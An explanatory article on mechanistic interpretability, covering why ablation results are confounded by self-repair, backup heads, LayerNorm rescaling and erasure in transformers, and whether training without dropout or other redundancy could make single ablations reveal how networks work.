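# Training neural networks without backup computation so that ablation shows how they work

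## Ablation, redundancy and the case for training without backups

Ablation means replacing the output of one part of a neural network while the network runs, to see what that part contributes. It is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. If the network's output gets much worse, the part mattered. If the network's output barely changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the part may be irrelevant, other parts may hold the same information, or a later part may have compensated for the loss. Ordinary networks often contain this kind of redundancy. Several lines of research try to train networks with less of it, so that ablating one part at a time accurately shows how the network works.

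### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. The list starts as an encoding of the token and its position. In each layer, the attention heads add information from earlier tokens to the list, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of simple units called neurons, adds the result of a computation on one token at a time. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the list into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction for the next token.

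Because every part adds to the same stream, the logits are close to a plain sum:

logits = (x₀ + a₁ + m₁ + … + a_L + m_L) · W / σ

Here x₀ is the starting encoding, a and m are the attention and MLP outputs of layers 1 to L, W is the fixed matrix, and σ is a scaling factor that depends on the size of the whole stream. With σ fixed, each part has its own term, so we can say that a head "writes 2 logits" for the word "Mary" when its term raises that word's score by 2.

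That figure is the head's direct effect, which is what it contributes to the output with every other part at its normal value. The total effect is how much the output changes when researchers ablate the head and let all the later parts react. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared the two effects for every layer of a language model with 7 billion parameters and found that the total effect was smaller for most prompts and layers. This is unexpected, because an ablation should also damage later parts that rely on the missing one. The total effect was smaller because later parts changed their outputs in ways that made up for some of the loss, a reaction known as self-repair.

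### What to put in place of the missing part

When experimenters ablate part of a network, they must choose what replaces its output. Zero ablation uses zeros, but zero has no special meaning inside a network, and later parts may depend on the usual output as a constant offset. Mean ablation uses the part's average output over some set of texts, and resample ablation uses its output on a different input.

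Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used mean ablation in what became the field's standard test case. They studied GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, on indirect object identification, where the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They averaged each head's output over sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names. The average no longer identifies the right name, but it still shows that the head is outputting a name.

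The choice of substitute strongly affects the result. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) point out that a substitute value deletes information that later parts needed and may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. To isolate the effect of deletion, they searched for the constant that does the least damage. On the GPT-2 task, the loss with this constant was, for the median component, 11% of the loss from zero ablation, 18% of that from resample ablation and 33% of that from mean ablation, so most of what the usual methods measured there was spoofing. Spoofing makes parts look more important than they are, which is the opposite of the error caused by redundancy, and it could still occur in a network without backups.

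### Circuits, and how to test them

A circuit is a small subset of a network's parts and connections said to carry out one behaviour. It should be sufficient, meaning that the behaviour survives when researchers ablate everything else, and necessary, meaning that the behaviour fails when they ablate the circuit. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, turn both into scores:

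sufficiency = performance with everything outside the circuit ablated ÷ normal performance

necessity = 1 − (performance with the circuit ablated ÷ normal performance)

A perfect circuit would score 1 on each. But Barez and colleagues write that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, partly because many behaviours run through several redundant pathways.

A circuit must also be faithful, which neither score measures. A faithful circuit works the way the whole network does, and does not merely give the same answers on the test inputs. Many papers use "faithfulness" for the weaker property of matching the network's output, and even scores for that property are unstable. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-tested published circuits and found that the scores changed a lot with seemingly minor details of the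 ablation. The seven earlier studies they reviewed had used seven different ablation methods.

### The backup heads of GPT-2 small

The circuit Wang and colleagues found has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and three "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. In the intact model, the right name's logit is on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's.

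To check that they had not missed any copies, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once. The margin fell by only 5%. When they measured direct effects again in the damaged model, they found other heads now writing the right name, and they labelled the eight strongest "backup name mover heads". In the intact model, four of these behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two copied the wrong name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement in *Conditional Co-Ablation* and saw the margin drop by 0.28 from 2.57, about 11%. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

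Wang and colleagues suspected that backup computation comes from dropout, a training method that switches off random units at each step and so rewards a network for working when parts are missing. Dropout cannot be the whole explanation, because McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without it.

The same study shows how easily a standard test can miss backups. Wang and colleagues also tested a reduced circuit without the backup heads, and it matched the full model's margin about as well as the 26-head circuit did. The difference appeared only when they ablated the same parts of the reduced circuit and the full model. The circuit then failed where the model kept working. They call a circuit complete if it still matches the model under such ablations, and their 26-head circuit is not fully complete either. A search for the most damaging ablations found cases where it differed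 from the model by up to 3.09 logits.

### Three forms of redundancy

A *dormant backup* does little until another part is removed, then takes over some of that part's work. Suppose head A adds 2 to the right answer's logit, while head B adds 0 when A is present and 1.4 once A is gone. A's direct effect is 2, but its total effect is only 0.6, because B makes up the rest. Ablating B alone has no effect, but ablating both heads lowers the logit by 2. B compensates for 70% of A's direct effect, which is roughly what McGrath and colleagues measured in the middle layers of their model. Dormant backups can also be hard to find. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part by any measurement of its activation, gradient or individual ablation effect in the intact model.

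Researchers disagree about how dormant such heads are. The numbers for B fit a switch that turns on when A fails, but they fit equally well a head that always writes 1.4 logits minus 0.7 times A's output. An ordinary ablation cannot distinguish the two because it only compares A present with A absent. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied the signal of two GPT-2 name movers in steps, from its normal value through neutral to the value for the opposite name. Of the ten later heads that the change could reach, seven responded linearly, each pushing against the name movers. Five of the seven were backup heads. This suggests that the heads already counteract the name movers in the intact model, and that ablation only removes the signal they were counteracting. By far the strongest response came from a head that normally lowers the right name's logit but does so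 less when the name movers weaken, so much of the apparent repair may be reduced suppression. The evidence covers ten heads in one small model, and Ahmad and colleagues say that it does not rule out true switches elsewhere.

*Parallel copies* do the same job at the same time. Suppose that A and B each write 2 units of some signal, and that a later part needs only 1 to work fully. Ablating either one alone leaves the behaviour intact, without any other part changing to compensate, but ablating both destroys it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe this as an OR gate, because either input is enough. They recommend the reverse experiment, running the network on a corrupted input and restoring one part at a time to its normal value. Restoring either copy brings the behaviour back, so this experiment detects both. It can miss the parts of an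 AND gate, where both inputs are needed and restoring only one does nothing. Ablating one copy can still have a measurable effect if A and B add their outputs directly to the logits. If each contributes 2 logits, ablating A halves their combined contribution of 4, which shows up in the logits but may not show up in the number of right answers.

In a *spread representation*, many units each carry a small amount of the information. If 100 units each contribute 0.02 logits, their total effect is 2 logits, and ablating one unit removes 1% of it. Single ablations measure each unit's effect accurately, and these effects add up to the right total, but no unit stands out from thousands of others with equally small effects.

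The scores defined above come out quite differently for the three cases:

| Form of redundancy | Loss from ablating one part | Loss from ablating all of them | Sufficiency of one part | Necessity of one part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant backup (part A) | 0.6 of 2 logits | everything | 1 | 0.3 |
| Parallel copies (either part) | nothing | everything | 1 | 0 |
| Spread representation (one unit of 100) | 0.02 of 2 logits | everything | 0.01 | 0.01 |

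A second difficulty usually accompanies spread representations, which is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by letting features share units. Each feature is then spread over many neurons that also serve other features, so ablating one neuron slightly damages several unrelated behaviours at once. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

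Researchers cannot always find a spare mechanism for a behaviour. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an automated search for circuits that track whether a word refers to something living. After the main circuit was deleted, the same search found no strong compact replacement in what remained. It could have missed a replacement spread over very many connections.

### The proposal

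One could handle redundancy in an ordinary network by ablating parts in combination, but this soon takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are 144 single ablations but 10,296 pairs, and the number of larger sets grows exponentially. The alternative is to change the training so that single ablations are enough. Researchers have tried or suggested leaving out dropout, holding most connection weights at exactly zero, allowing only a few units to be active on any one input, training for separate modules, and penalising information that is spread over many units. Barez and colleagues group work of this kind under "interpretability-by-design". They think superposition happens because ordinary architectures permit it, not because it is inevitable.

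An evaluation of any such method should establish which form of redundancy it acts on, how much it reduces capability and robustness, and whether the resulting circuits are cleaner. There is no reason to expect one method to deal with all three forms of redundancy. For instance, a penalty on spread representations could gather a feature into a single unit but leave a second copy of that unit untouched.

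"Cleaner" is also ambiguous, because a smaller circuit, a more readable unit and less self-repair are three different results. Researchers usually measure circuit size by pruning, a search for the smallest set of parts that still performs a task when all the others are ablated. Pruning tends to discard copies. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour keeps only one input of each OR gate, so a network with two complete copies of a mechanism can yield the same small circuit as a network with one. Readability depends on what a unit responds to, and a neuron that fires only for the name "Mary" may still have a duplicate. Neither circuit size nor readability would reveal the 1.4 logits that B supplies once A is ablated. To measure self-repair, researchers have to compare direct with total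 effects, or ablate suspected backups together with the parts they replace.

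## Why networks compensate for removed parts

Self-repair has several sources, and a training method that removes one can leave the others in place. After an ablation, a later part may take over some of the missing part's work. A later part that normally lowers the answer's logit may lower it less. The normalisation step may also scale up everything that remains. Each of these reduces the measured damage, but only the first involves a backup in the usual sense.

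### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues measured compensation in a 32-layer model built and trained like Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind. Its training used no dropout or random skipping of whole layers, so it was not designed to encourage backup computation. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and tracked the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token.

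For each prompt they ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time. They took substitutes from 15 other prompts, because the result varied a lot from one substitute to the next. They then compared the direct effect of every later layer with its value in the intact model. The sum of these changes is the compensatory effect:

compensatory effect = Σ (direct effect after the ablation − direct effect in the intact model), over all later attention and MLP layers

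Suppose an attention layer adds 2 to the logit for "baseball". Ablating that layer makes a later attention layer add 1.1 instead of 0.5, and makes the later MLP layers together subtract 0.7 instead of 1.5. The compensatory effect is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, so the logit falls by 0.6 instead of 2.

In the middle layers of the real model, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. It was incomplete on average at every layer after the thirteenth. The pattern was most predictable at layer 23, where a linear fit between direct and compensatory effects explained 92% of the variance. This figure does not measure how complete the compensation was. The pattern did not hold for early layers, which have almost no direct effect but supply much of what later layers use, or for the last layers, which have little after them that could compensate.

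These totals combine two kinds of compensation. In the examples that McGrath and colleagues examined closely, ablating one attention layer made a single later attention layer raise the answer's logit much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLP layers, which lower the logit of the top-ranked token in the intact model, lower it less when the attention layer that raised it is ablated. McGrath and colleagues call this lowering erasure. Attention layers played the larger role after ablations early in the network, but at layer 23, where self-repair was most regular, almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers erasing less rather than from another layer taking over.

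McGrath and colleagues separate the two reactions with a toy model whose output is x + f, where x is an early part's contribution, normally 2, and f is a later part's. An eraser always writes f = −x, so the output is 0 whether or not x is there. A backup writes 0 while x has its normal value and 2 otherwise, so the output is always 2. Ablating x therefore doesn't change either network's output. But deleting the eraser would raise the intact network's output from 0 to 2, while deleting the backup would have no effect unless x was also ablated. Training could therefore remove a pure backup without harming the intact network, but an eraser is part of how the intact network computes its answer.

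### Self-repair on general text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads instead of whole layers, and general text instead of factual prompts. They used models from several families, including GPT-2, Llama and Pythia, a set of open models made for research. Their measure was:

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

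Suppose ablating an attention head removes its direct effect of 0.5 logits on the correct token, but that token's logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3 logits. A typical head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda averaged self-repair over the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was highest.

Many heads in the later layers of these models showed self-repair, which was usually partial and very noisy. Compensation for the same head could be negligible on one token and exceed the head's entire direct effect on another, where ablating the helpful head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that no simple rule, such as a fixed 70% repair in late layers, would hold, and that a single clean explanation was unlikely.

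They were less worried about circuit research than this might suggest. A few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so the important ones can often be identified even when the fractional error is large. The errors are more serious for borderline parts and on narrow tasks where the repair is complete.

### How LayerNorm restores part of a lost logit

Some of this self-repair happens without any head or neuron changing its output. The formula for the logits includes LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by σ, a number that grows with the stream's overall size. Many recent models use the similar RMSNorm, which has the same effect. Removing a head's output tends to shrink the stream, because a head that promotes the right token often writes in a similar direction to other parts that promote it. Dividing by the smaller σ then enlarges whatever is left.

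For a head with no other heads or neurons after it, Rushing and Nanda derive the change exactly:

change in logit = (σ/σ′ − 1) · original logit + (σ/σ′) · change in direct effect

Here σ is the scaling factor before the ablation and σ′ is the factor after it. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and σ/σ′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so a 2% rescaling offsets 38% of the head's direct effect.

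The size of this illusion depends on whether researchers measure a single logit or the margin between two. Suppose a rival token has a logit of 7 and the head contributes nothing to it. The margin between the tokens is 3, and without rescaling the ablation would reduce it to 2.5. LayerNorm's rescaling raises the two logits from 9.5 and 7 to 9.69 and 7.14, so the margin is 2.55. It restores only 0.05 of the lost 0.5 because it raises the rival's logit too.

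Pythia-160M provides a clean test of LayerNorm's role because its attention heads and MLP run in parallel within each layer, so only LayerNorm follows a head in the last layer. Rushing and Nanda still found self-repair there. For one such head, on the tokens where it mattered most, σ (the standard deviation LayerNorm divides by) fell on 91% of tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation.

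Across models, they estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. This estimate is rough because the percentages for single tokens were so extreme that they capped each one between 0 and 100 before averaging. They warn that the result may partly reflect how often LayerNorm's contribution exceeded the head's whole direct effect. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) give a separate indication of the size of LayerNorm's effect. They subtracted each head's output from the final residual stream of GPT-2 small and calculated the change in the correct token's logit, once with σ held fixed and once with σ recalculated. The two results differed by 49% of the average effect.

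Rescaling does not explain all of the compensation. When Gong and colleagues held σ fixed, their method identified GPT-2's backup heads more accurately, scoring 0.983 instead of 0.941, where 1 is perfect. Rescaling had been adding noise to the signal from those heads, not creating it. Rushing and Nanda also worry that ablations put a network into states that no real input produces, so some "repair" may be an uninteresting side effect of the disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tests a version of this worry in an image model by comparing ablations with disturbances of equal size that are unrelated to what the ablated block computed. The compensation depended on the block's content, not on the size of the disturbance.

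### Erasure neurons and suppression heads

Rushing and Nanda traced more of the self-repair to individual neurons in the final MLP layer. The neurons that compensated most were usually performing erasure, meaning that they lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. They did this even when the MLP layer as a whole raised that logit.

On any one token, a few neurons accounted for a large share of the self-repair. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the layer, made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons that compensated most changed with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens. About 40% of the neurons in the layer also shifted by small amounts that partly cancelled out. A training method could not target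 this kind of self-repair by deleting a fixed list of neurons.

Attention heads can also lower the logit of a word that earlier parts of the network predict. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small that does this when the word has already appeared in the text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the network predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. This behaviour accounts for about 77% of the head's effect on ordinary text.

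The same head lowers the right name's logit on the indirect object task, where the right answer is also a word from earlier in the sentence. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers, this head and a similar one in layer 11 had less to suppress, which accounted for 39% of the self-repair. The backup name mover heads also contributed to the self-repair. They attend less to a name when the name movers have copied it, so after the ablation they attended to it more and partly took over the copying.

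### Opposition already present in the intact network

Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation in general is an opposition already present in the intact network, which ablation releases. They tested GPT-2's name movers as a check on a larger experiment, which used four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models judged whether statements were true or false. Ahmad and colleagues paired each true statement with a false one that differed in one attribute, and measured the margin between the logits for the right and wrong verdicts.

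In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set these core neurons to different points on a scale, λ. At λ = 1 they have their normal value, at λ = −1 the value from the partner statement, and at λ = 0 the midpoint, which carries no information about the verdict. At each point they measured how much a later unit contributed to the right verdict, by replacing its activity with its activity on the partner statement. The units were neurons and directions in the weights of attention heads and MLPs, selected because their outputs raise or lower words related to truth and falsity. The results roughly followed a straight line:

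contribution = own + γ · λ

The constant "own" is the part that does not depend on the core neurons, and γ is the strength of the connection to them. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which are counterweights: their contribution rises as the core signal weakens. The other 16 were relays, whose contribution weakens along with the core signal.

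One neuron in Mistral has a constant of −0.39 and a slope of −0.40. By the formula, it lowers the right verdict's margin by 0.79 logits in the intact model, by 0.39 at the midpoint, and by almost nothing when the signal is fully inverted. If an ablation moved the core to the midpoint, the 0.40-logit difference would be counted as self-repair, even though the neuron would still be lowering the right verdict's margin.

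To test the formula, Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at λ = 1, 0 and −1 and then measured the responses at ½ and −½. The lines predicted 65 to 91% of the variance, depending on the model, but smooth curves predicted these points better. These results suggest that the response is gradual rather than a sudden switch, though not necessarily linear. Most responses levelled off past full inversion. The strength of a connection also correlated with how closely the core's output weights matched the later unit's input weights, which is hard to explain if the connection appears only after damage.

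This account conflicts less with McGrath and colleagues' results than its wording suggests. The MLP erasure they describe is already a form of constant opposition. Even the attention takeover could be a graded response rather than a switch, because they did not vary the signal in steps, and a regular relationship between direct and compensatory effects across prompts is consistent with either.

Ahmad and colleagues disagree more sharply with Rushing and Nanda, who thought a single explanation unlikely. Ahmad and colleagues argue that zero, mean and resample ablation all place the signal at an uncontrolled λ that differs from prompt to prompt, which could produce much of the noise. This is plausible, but their main evidence comes from one task, one answer position and units chosen for their vocabulary, while Rushing and Nanda used up to a million tokens of general text. The amount of compensation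 also varied widely. When the signal was inverted on true statements, overriding one Gemma neuron removed a contribution equal to 17% of the lost margin, compared with about 1% for Llama's featured neuron.

The two studies also report very different figures for normalisation. In the three models where Ahmad and colleagues checked, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the changes in the featured neurons. But they replaced a signal with its opposite, which does not necessarily shrink the stream, and they accept that deleting a signal does cause rescaling. Their figure therefore does not refute the 30% estimate.

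Other work suggests that layers often oppose each other. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that layers partly undo the output of the layer just before them. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) traces this cancellation to general damping by the MLPs, which remove 10 to 47% of a given direction in the stream per layer. Unlike copy suppression, this damping is an average over directions and not a response to a particular word. If it is widespread, ablating almost any part would also reduce this damping.

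### Why training might produce self-repair

McGrath and colleagues were puzzled that a model compensates for damage that never occurs in use, since this seems to waste parameters. They conjectured that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights during training, occasionally breaks parts of the network. This "natural dropout" would favor spare capacity even when the training method has no dropout. They offered no experiment to support this. Compensation is also less puzzling if the compensating parts have other uses. For example, a head that stops the model from repeating "love" is useful in normal operation, so training could produce it even if no part of the network ever broke.

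They mention superposition as a rival explanation, again without testing it. For example, features that share units might interfere with one another, and later layers might learn to subtract the interference, acting as erasers. Finding more self-repair in networks with more superposition would support the idea, but would not show which caused the other.

Iterative refinement has more evidence behind it. On this view, the residual stream holds a partial answer, and each layer reduces the remaining error. Several heads may be able to copy a name, and once the earliest one has done so, the later ones contribute less. If an experimenter ablates the earliest head, the name has not yet been copied when the stream reaches the next capable head, which can copy it instead.

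Rushing and Nanda report that GPT-2's backup heads copy names in some ordinary text, without any ablation. The backup heads also begin copying when they receive the residual stream as it was before the name movers acted. In GPT-2 medium, one head writes less for the right token the more of its own output experimenters add back to its input. A head would behave this way if it responded to whether its task was already done.

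Refinement cannot explain every part of the network. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that two common kinds of head show no self-repair, namely heads that attend to the previous token and induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. They suggest that some operations are too basic or too resource-intensive for several layers to share.

### What a change of training could reach

Rescaling comes from the architecture, so a network with exactly one mechanism for each behaviour would still show it if the network divided the stream by a factor that depends on the stream's size. Experimenters can hold that factor fixed during a measurement, which requires no retraining, or remove it from the model. Baroni and colleagues replaced LayerNorm's variable factor in GPT-2 with a constant, one block at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each change. Calculations that held the factor fixed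 then matched the true direct effects exactly.

On filtered text, the models' loss, a measure of prediction error, was modestly higher than the best comparison model's, by 0.03 to 0.10, and longer fine-tuning did not remove the difference. The models also became overconfident, and the largest one failed badly on a few unusual sequences. Baroni and colleagues did not measure self-repair by heads and neurons, which a constant factor would not prevent.

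Takeovers and suppression depend on learned weights, so training can in principle change them. The residual stream makes both easy because every later layer can read what earlier layers wrote and add to it or cancel it, but it does not determine which heads learn to do so. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on the indirect object task increased the self-repair of one name mover. It suggests dropout and a growing number of backup heads as causes but tests neither. The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues followed were present before instruction tuning, so a method aimed at them would probably have to act during the main training run.

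Removing suppression is likely to harm a network's predictions more than removing pure backups. McDougall and colleagues found that GPT-2's copy-suppression head lowers the model's loss and reduces its overconfidence, while most other heads increase it. Eliminating such heads would therefore make predictions worse unless the correction came from elsewhere. It may be better to keep them and account for them, since many can be identified in the intact network by how they lower the right answer's score. Pure backups are harder to detect in the intact network.

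Training without dropout does not prevent either reaction, but it might reduce them. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, than in GPT-2. But Pythia also uses separate matrices for encoding tokens and producing logits, while GPT-2 uses one matrix for both, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dropout.

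## Removing dropout

The simplest proposed change is to train without dropout, which Wang and colleagues suspected of causing GPT-2's backup heads. This requires changing only one training setting and has no downside in most language-model training. However, developers of large models mostly stopped using dropout years ago, and their models still show self-repair.

### How dropout works

At each training step, dropout keeps each unit in a layer with probability q and sets the outputs of the others to zero. It divides the outputs it keeps by q, so that dropout doesn't change the average output the next layer receives from each unit. For example, if a unit outputs 3 and q is 0.75, the next layer receives 4 with probability 0.75 and 0 with probability 0.25, which averages 3. After training, all units stay on and the scaling stops.

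Papers usually quote the dropout rate, which is 1 − q. This rate fell from 0.5 in the original 2012 work to 0.1 in the language models BERT, GPT-2 and T5 (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025, *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*). Dropout was originally meant to prevent co-adaptation, in which a unit is useful only in combination with particular other units. Because dropout may remove any of those others, training favors units that are useful by themselves.

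Gao, Luo and colleagues explain in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) that dropout in a transformer often acts on MLP neurons or on attention weights, the fractions that set how much a head takes from each earlier token. It does not usually remove whole attention heads, but zeroing one attention weight can have nearly the same effect. A name mover that takes nearly everything from "Mary" copies almost nothing when that weight is zero. At a dropout rate of 0.1, this would happen to any one name mover in a tenth of such sentences, and to all three at once in about one in a thousand. A later head that copied the name in those cases would lower the training loss. Without dropout, those cases never occur during training, so nothing directly rewards a head for handling them.

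### The smallest case

A model with two weights is enough to show why dropout rewards parallel copies. Both inputs are always 1, the target is 1, and the output is w₁ + w₂. Since the inputs are identical, either one would be enough. If dropout acts on the inputs, the expected squared error is the error of the average output plus the variance that dropout adds:

expected loss = (1 − w₁ − w₂)² + ((1 − q)/q) · (w₁² + w₂²)

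At q = ½ the factor (1 − q)/q is 1. A model that uses only the first input has a loss of (1 − w₁)² + w₁², which is lowest at w₁ = ½, where it equals ½. A model that uses both inputs has its lowest loss, 1/9 + 2/9 = ⅓, at w₁ = w₂ = ⅓.

A second copy lowers the average error because dropout is less likely to remove both copies than to remove a single one. With one copy, the scaled output is 1, the correct value, half of the time and 0 the other half, so the average squared error is ½. With two copies, each contributes ⅔ when present. The output is 4/3 if both survive and ⅔ if one does, and the squared error is 1/9 in either case. The output is 0 only when both copies are dropped, which happens a quarter of the time.

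More copies lower the loss further. With n identical inputs and a dropout rate of q = ½, the best loss is 1/(n + 1). At GPT-2's dropout rate of 0.1, the best loss is 0.1 with one copy and about 0.053 with two, so a second copy still removes almost half of the loss.

Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, prove a general version for linear networks with one hidden layer. If uᵢ and vᵢ are the outgoing and incoming weights of hidden unit i, and the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, dropout on the hidden units adds this penalty to the ordinary loss:

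penalty = ((1 − q)/q) · Σ ‖uᵢ‖² ‖vᵢ‖²

Here ‖u‖² is the sum of the squared weights. At the best solution, the product of incoming and outgoing weight sizes is the same for every hidden unit. Dropout therefore favors many units with limited influence over a few important ones. For autoencoders (networks that reconstruct their own input), any amount of dropout provably has this effect, provided that the same weights encode and decode. *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2019) extends the analysis of the penalty to deeper linear networks.

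### Why the copies can remain without dropout

Without dropout, the loss in the two-weight model is (1 − w₁ − w₂)². Every pair of weights that sums to 1 has zero loss, including (1, 0), which uses one copy, and (½, ½), which uses two. Something else in the training must therefore determine which pair the model learns.

One candidate is weight decay, which nearly all language-model training uses. It penalizes the sum of the squared weights, so in this model it has the same form as the dropout penalty and also favors two equal copies. An L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, favors neither one copy nor two. Only a penalty on the number of nonzero weights favors a single copy.

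| Added penalty | Cost of one copy (1, 0) | Cost of two copies (½, ½) | Favored solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares (weight decay) | 1 | ½ | Two equal copies |
| Sum of absolute values (L1) | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Number of nonzero weights | 1 | 2 | One copy |

With no penalty, the result depends on the initial weights. The gradient is −2(1 − w₁ − w₂) for both weights, so plain gradient descent changes them by the same amount and preserves their initial difference. If they start at 0.1 and 0.3, they end at 0.4 and 0.6. Networks normally start with small random weights, so both copies would typically end up with similar weights.

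Weight decay encourages copies less than dropout does when each copy is a hidden unit with its own incoming and outgoing weight. One unit with both weights at 1 passes on a signal of 1, and its squared weights sum to 2. Two units that each pass on ½ need weights of √½, and their four squared weights also sum to 2, so weight decay penalizes both arrangements equally. The dropout penalty multiplies each unit's two squared weights and then adds the products, so it falls from 1 for one unit to ½ for two. Removing dropout can therefore remove a pressure toward copies, but it does not create any pressure against them.

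All of this is derived for small linear models, not observed in transformers. It also covers only parallel copies, because neither input can react to the loss of the other. Parallel copies both contribute in the intact network, so they receive gradients with or without dropout. Dormant backups may depend more on dropout, because a head that acts only when another head is missing would get no training signal if no head ever went missing. Heads that do the same job in other sentences, or that suppress a word for a useful reason, would still get a training signal without dropout.

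### Dropout, polysemantic neurons and superposition

Redundancy takes up space, so dropout may also change how many features a network stores and how it distributes them over neurons. The main results seem to conflict. There is an argument that dropout encourages polysemantic neurons, but two sets of experiments suggest that it reduces superposition.

*Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) treats each layer as a noisy channel. If each layer holds as much information as it can, with no redundancy, a dropout rate of D destroys a fraction D of the remaining information at every layer, leaving a fraction (1 − D)ᴺ after N layers. A network that uses an error-correcting code stores information redundantly so that it can recover the missing pieces, and it can carry a fraction of about 1 − D of its capacity through all the layers. With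 a dropout rate of 0.1 and 12 layers, the network without redundancy keeps 28% of its capacity, while the network with the code can keep about 90%.

If each neuron represents its own feature, dropping a neuron removes that feature. Marshall and Kirchner therefore expect dropout to spread features over several neurons, which then become polysemantic, each responding to several features. To test for redundancy, they trained an image autoencoder at various dropout rates and examined how its activations varied across inputs. At higher rates, more of the variation lay along a few directions, as it would if many neurons carried overlapping information. This supports the claim that dropout increases redundancy, but it is weaker evidence that dropout makes neurons polysemantic. They did not count polysemantic neurons, and neurons that were exact copies of one another would produce the same pattern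 even if each responded to a single feature.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured the number of features instead. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activation, the number of effective features is

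F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four features with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one has 97% and the others have 1% each, F is about 1.2. The paper's measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. A value above 1 means the layer has more effective features than neurons.

They trained small MLPs on three tasks, each of which was to determine whether four bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The hidden layers had 16 to 128 neurons, and the dropout rates ranged from 0 to 0.9. The number of effective features fell steadily as the dropout rate rose, by up to 50%, and it fell more sharply in narrow networks than in wide ones.

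Bereska and colleagues explain this by distinguishing polysemanticity from superposition. If dropout makes each feature occupy several neurons, individual neurons can become more polysemantic even though the layer has room for fewer features. The sensitivity of narrow networks fits this explanation, but the researchers present it as a proposal and did not test it separately. Accuracy also fell as the dropout rate rose, so the networks may never have learned some of the missing features.

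An informal experiment with toy autoencoders partly addresses that concern. The smallest had to store five features in two units. Without dropout, and with features that rarely occurred, it stored all five as evenly spaced directions, like the corners of a pentagon. With dropout it stored at most four, in pairs that shared one unit, one as a positive value and the other as a negative. Performance suffered at the dropout rate of 0.4, but an autoencoder trained without dropout to the same performance still had much more superposition, so poor training alone did not explain the difference. Dropout reduced superposition except when features occurred often and differed in importance. In that case, it led to weak storage of the less important features and slightly more superposition.

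The pentagon shows why dropout can penalize superposition while favoring copies. Telling five features apart with two units requires both activations, and if one is missing, several features look alike. A feature copied across two units can still be identified from either one.

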